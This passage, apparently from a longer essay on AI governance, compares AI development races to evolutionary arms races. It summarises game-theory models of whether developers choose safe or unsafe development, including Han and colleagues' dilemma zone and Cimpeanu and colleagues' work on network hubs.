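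Foresight does not always make a race safer. A developer may rush to deploy a dangerous system because it expects its rival to do the same, as in Tan's model. Competition between gazelles and cheetahs does not show this effect, since gazelles cannot become faster in anticipation of faster cheetahs.

Frank emphasises that people, unlike elk, can limit competition through agreements and regulation, such as bans on steroids in sport or limits on working hours. Whether everyone would vote for a limit depends on its form. If one bull's antlers are 120 centimetres long and another's are 100, halving both leaves the first bull ahead. A cap of 60 centimetres would make them equal, so the leading bull might prefer the arms race to the cap. Whitfield makes a similar point about politics, arguing that people who oppose limits on wasteful competition are often the ones winning it. A leading AI developer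 could likewise support a rule that slows all developers proportionally but oppose a fixed limit on computing power.

Animals also cooperate. Prairie dogs warn one another about hawks, and different species often provide each other with food or protection. Honeybee workers police their hive by eating eggs laid by other workers. But these arrangements last only as long as they help the animals involved, or their relatives, leave descendants. By contrast, a government can punish a developer for breaking a rule even if obeying it would have lowered the developer's profits.

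Organisms, like AI developers, can share a hazard. Solé describes the "Suicide King", in which parasites evolve in a way that drives their hosts to extinction. The parasites presumably die out too if they have nowhere else to live. Vermeij and Roopnarine argue that intense competition for scarce resources makes a community more vulnerable to extinctions that lead to further extinctions. The competitors therefore have a common interest in preventing a collapse. Natural selection may not prevent one, because a harmful trait can spread long before the collapse it causes.

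### Evolutionary models of AI races

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, uses evolutionary game theory to study AI races. In its main model, pairs of developers race to complete W rounds of work and win a prize B. Safety precautions slightly reduce a developer's payoff each round. Unsafe developers skip them and work s times as fast, but lose everything if they suffer a setback, which has probability p_r. Developers also earn a small benefit each round, but an unsafe developer gets nothing that round if someone discovers it is being unsafe.

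There are three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Developers sometimes compare results and imitate whoever is doing better. If developer A earns f_A and developer B earns f_B, A copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where β measures how strongly success influences imitation. When β is 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time.

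When the prize is large and can be won soon, it matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. The next table leaves out those earnings and shows each developer's payoff per round when the prize is worth 100 per round and unsafe developers are 50 percent faster.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | One unsafe, one safe | Both unsafe | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
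| 20% | 50 / 50 | 120 / 0 | 60 / 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 / 50 | 60 / 0 | 30 / 30 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 / 50 | 45 / 0 | 22.5 / 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 / 50 | 15 / 0 | 7.5 / 7.5 | Safe |

At a risk of 60 percent, a developer that switches from safe to unsafe against a safe rival gains 10, while the rival loses 50, so step 4 fails here too. The model has two thresholds:

- Developers are better off if all of them are safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent in this example.
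- Safety is more likely to spread when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. At that point, a safe developer does better on average than an unsafe one if half its rivals are safe and half are unsafe.

Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would prefer safety. They recommend regulation there but not below the first threshold, where unsafe development earns developers more. That recommendation depends on measuring social welfare narrowly, as the developers' average payoff. If a setback with a 20 percent risk also harmed millions of other people, the case for leaving developers unregulated would be much weaker.

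The conditional strategy doesn't help in a short race, because its one safe round lets an unsafe rival get ahead and win. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and the problem can be reversed, so that safe strategies spread even when unsafe development would be better for both developers. With Han and colleagues' numbers, two safe developers earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) if nobody ever catches them, so unsafe development is better for both when the risk, p_r, is below 50 percent. In both kinds of race, the dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. In a short race, this is because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

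Stafford and Trager criticise this approach for leaving out strategic choice and assuming that natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. They also say that real failures affect other players. The criticism is partly unfair. Developers in the model copy successful behaviour instead of dying out, and unsafe behaviour often wins. Han and colleagues also tested a version with shared setbacks and found the same thresholds for short races. One likely reason is that a safe developer that loses the race has almost nothing left to lose from a setback. Sharing the risk matters more in models where a disaster leaves losers worse off than before.

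The objection about strategic choice is stronger. In the row for a 70 percent risk, a developer that expects its rival to be safe should be safe too, since it gets 50 instead of 45. Two developers that trusted each other, or could inspect each other's work, could therefore both choose safety and have no reason to change. Imitation leads to unsafe behaviour instead, because a developer gets nothing if it is the only safe one. At a 60 percent risk, foresight alone makes no difference in a single race, because a developer gets more by being unsafe whatever its rival does.

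Fernández Domingos and Han later added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham and colleagues report that in this model the always-unsafe strategy is most common at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent, and the conditionally safe strategy at 90 percent. Two players using the new strategy would be unsafe in every round, while two conditionally safe players would always be safe. The model therefore points to much safer behaviour at 90 percent than at 60, but people in the race experiment behaved almost identically at both levels. But the experiment is a weak test of the model, which describes the strategies that spread over the long run, because the players took part in a short race.

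*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who differ in how many rivals they have. They all choose from the same speeds, so the model does not cover a technique that speeds up one developer more than another. In short races, unsafe behaviour is much less common in networks where a few developers, called hubs, have many connections. Making a small number of hubs permanently safe reduces unsafe behaviour further. In very long races, making only the largest hub in a population of 1,000 permanently safe is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when some risk-taking would have been better for the developers.

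The hubs have this influence because the model adds up a developer's payoffs from all its races. At a risk of 60 percent, a safe hub with 40 safe rivals earns 2,000, while an unsafe developer with four safe rivals earns only 240, so the smaller developer copies the hub. An unsafe hub also has influence, but its earnings fall to 1,200 once its rivals have copied it, so it tends to lose out to safe hubs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, the results were almost the same as in a population without hubs. The safe hub then earns 50 per race and the unsafe developer earns 60, so the unsafe developer no longer has a reason to copy the hub. Adding up the payoffs may suit a company that sells in many separate markets, but a developer racing 40 rivals to build the first superintelligent system can win that prize only once.
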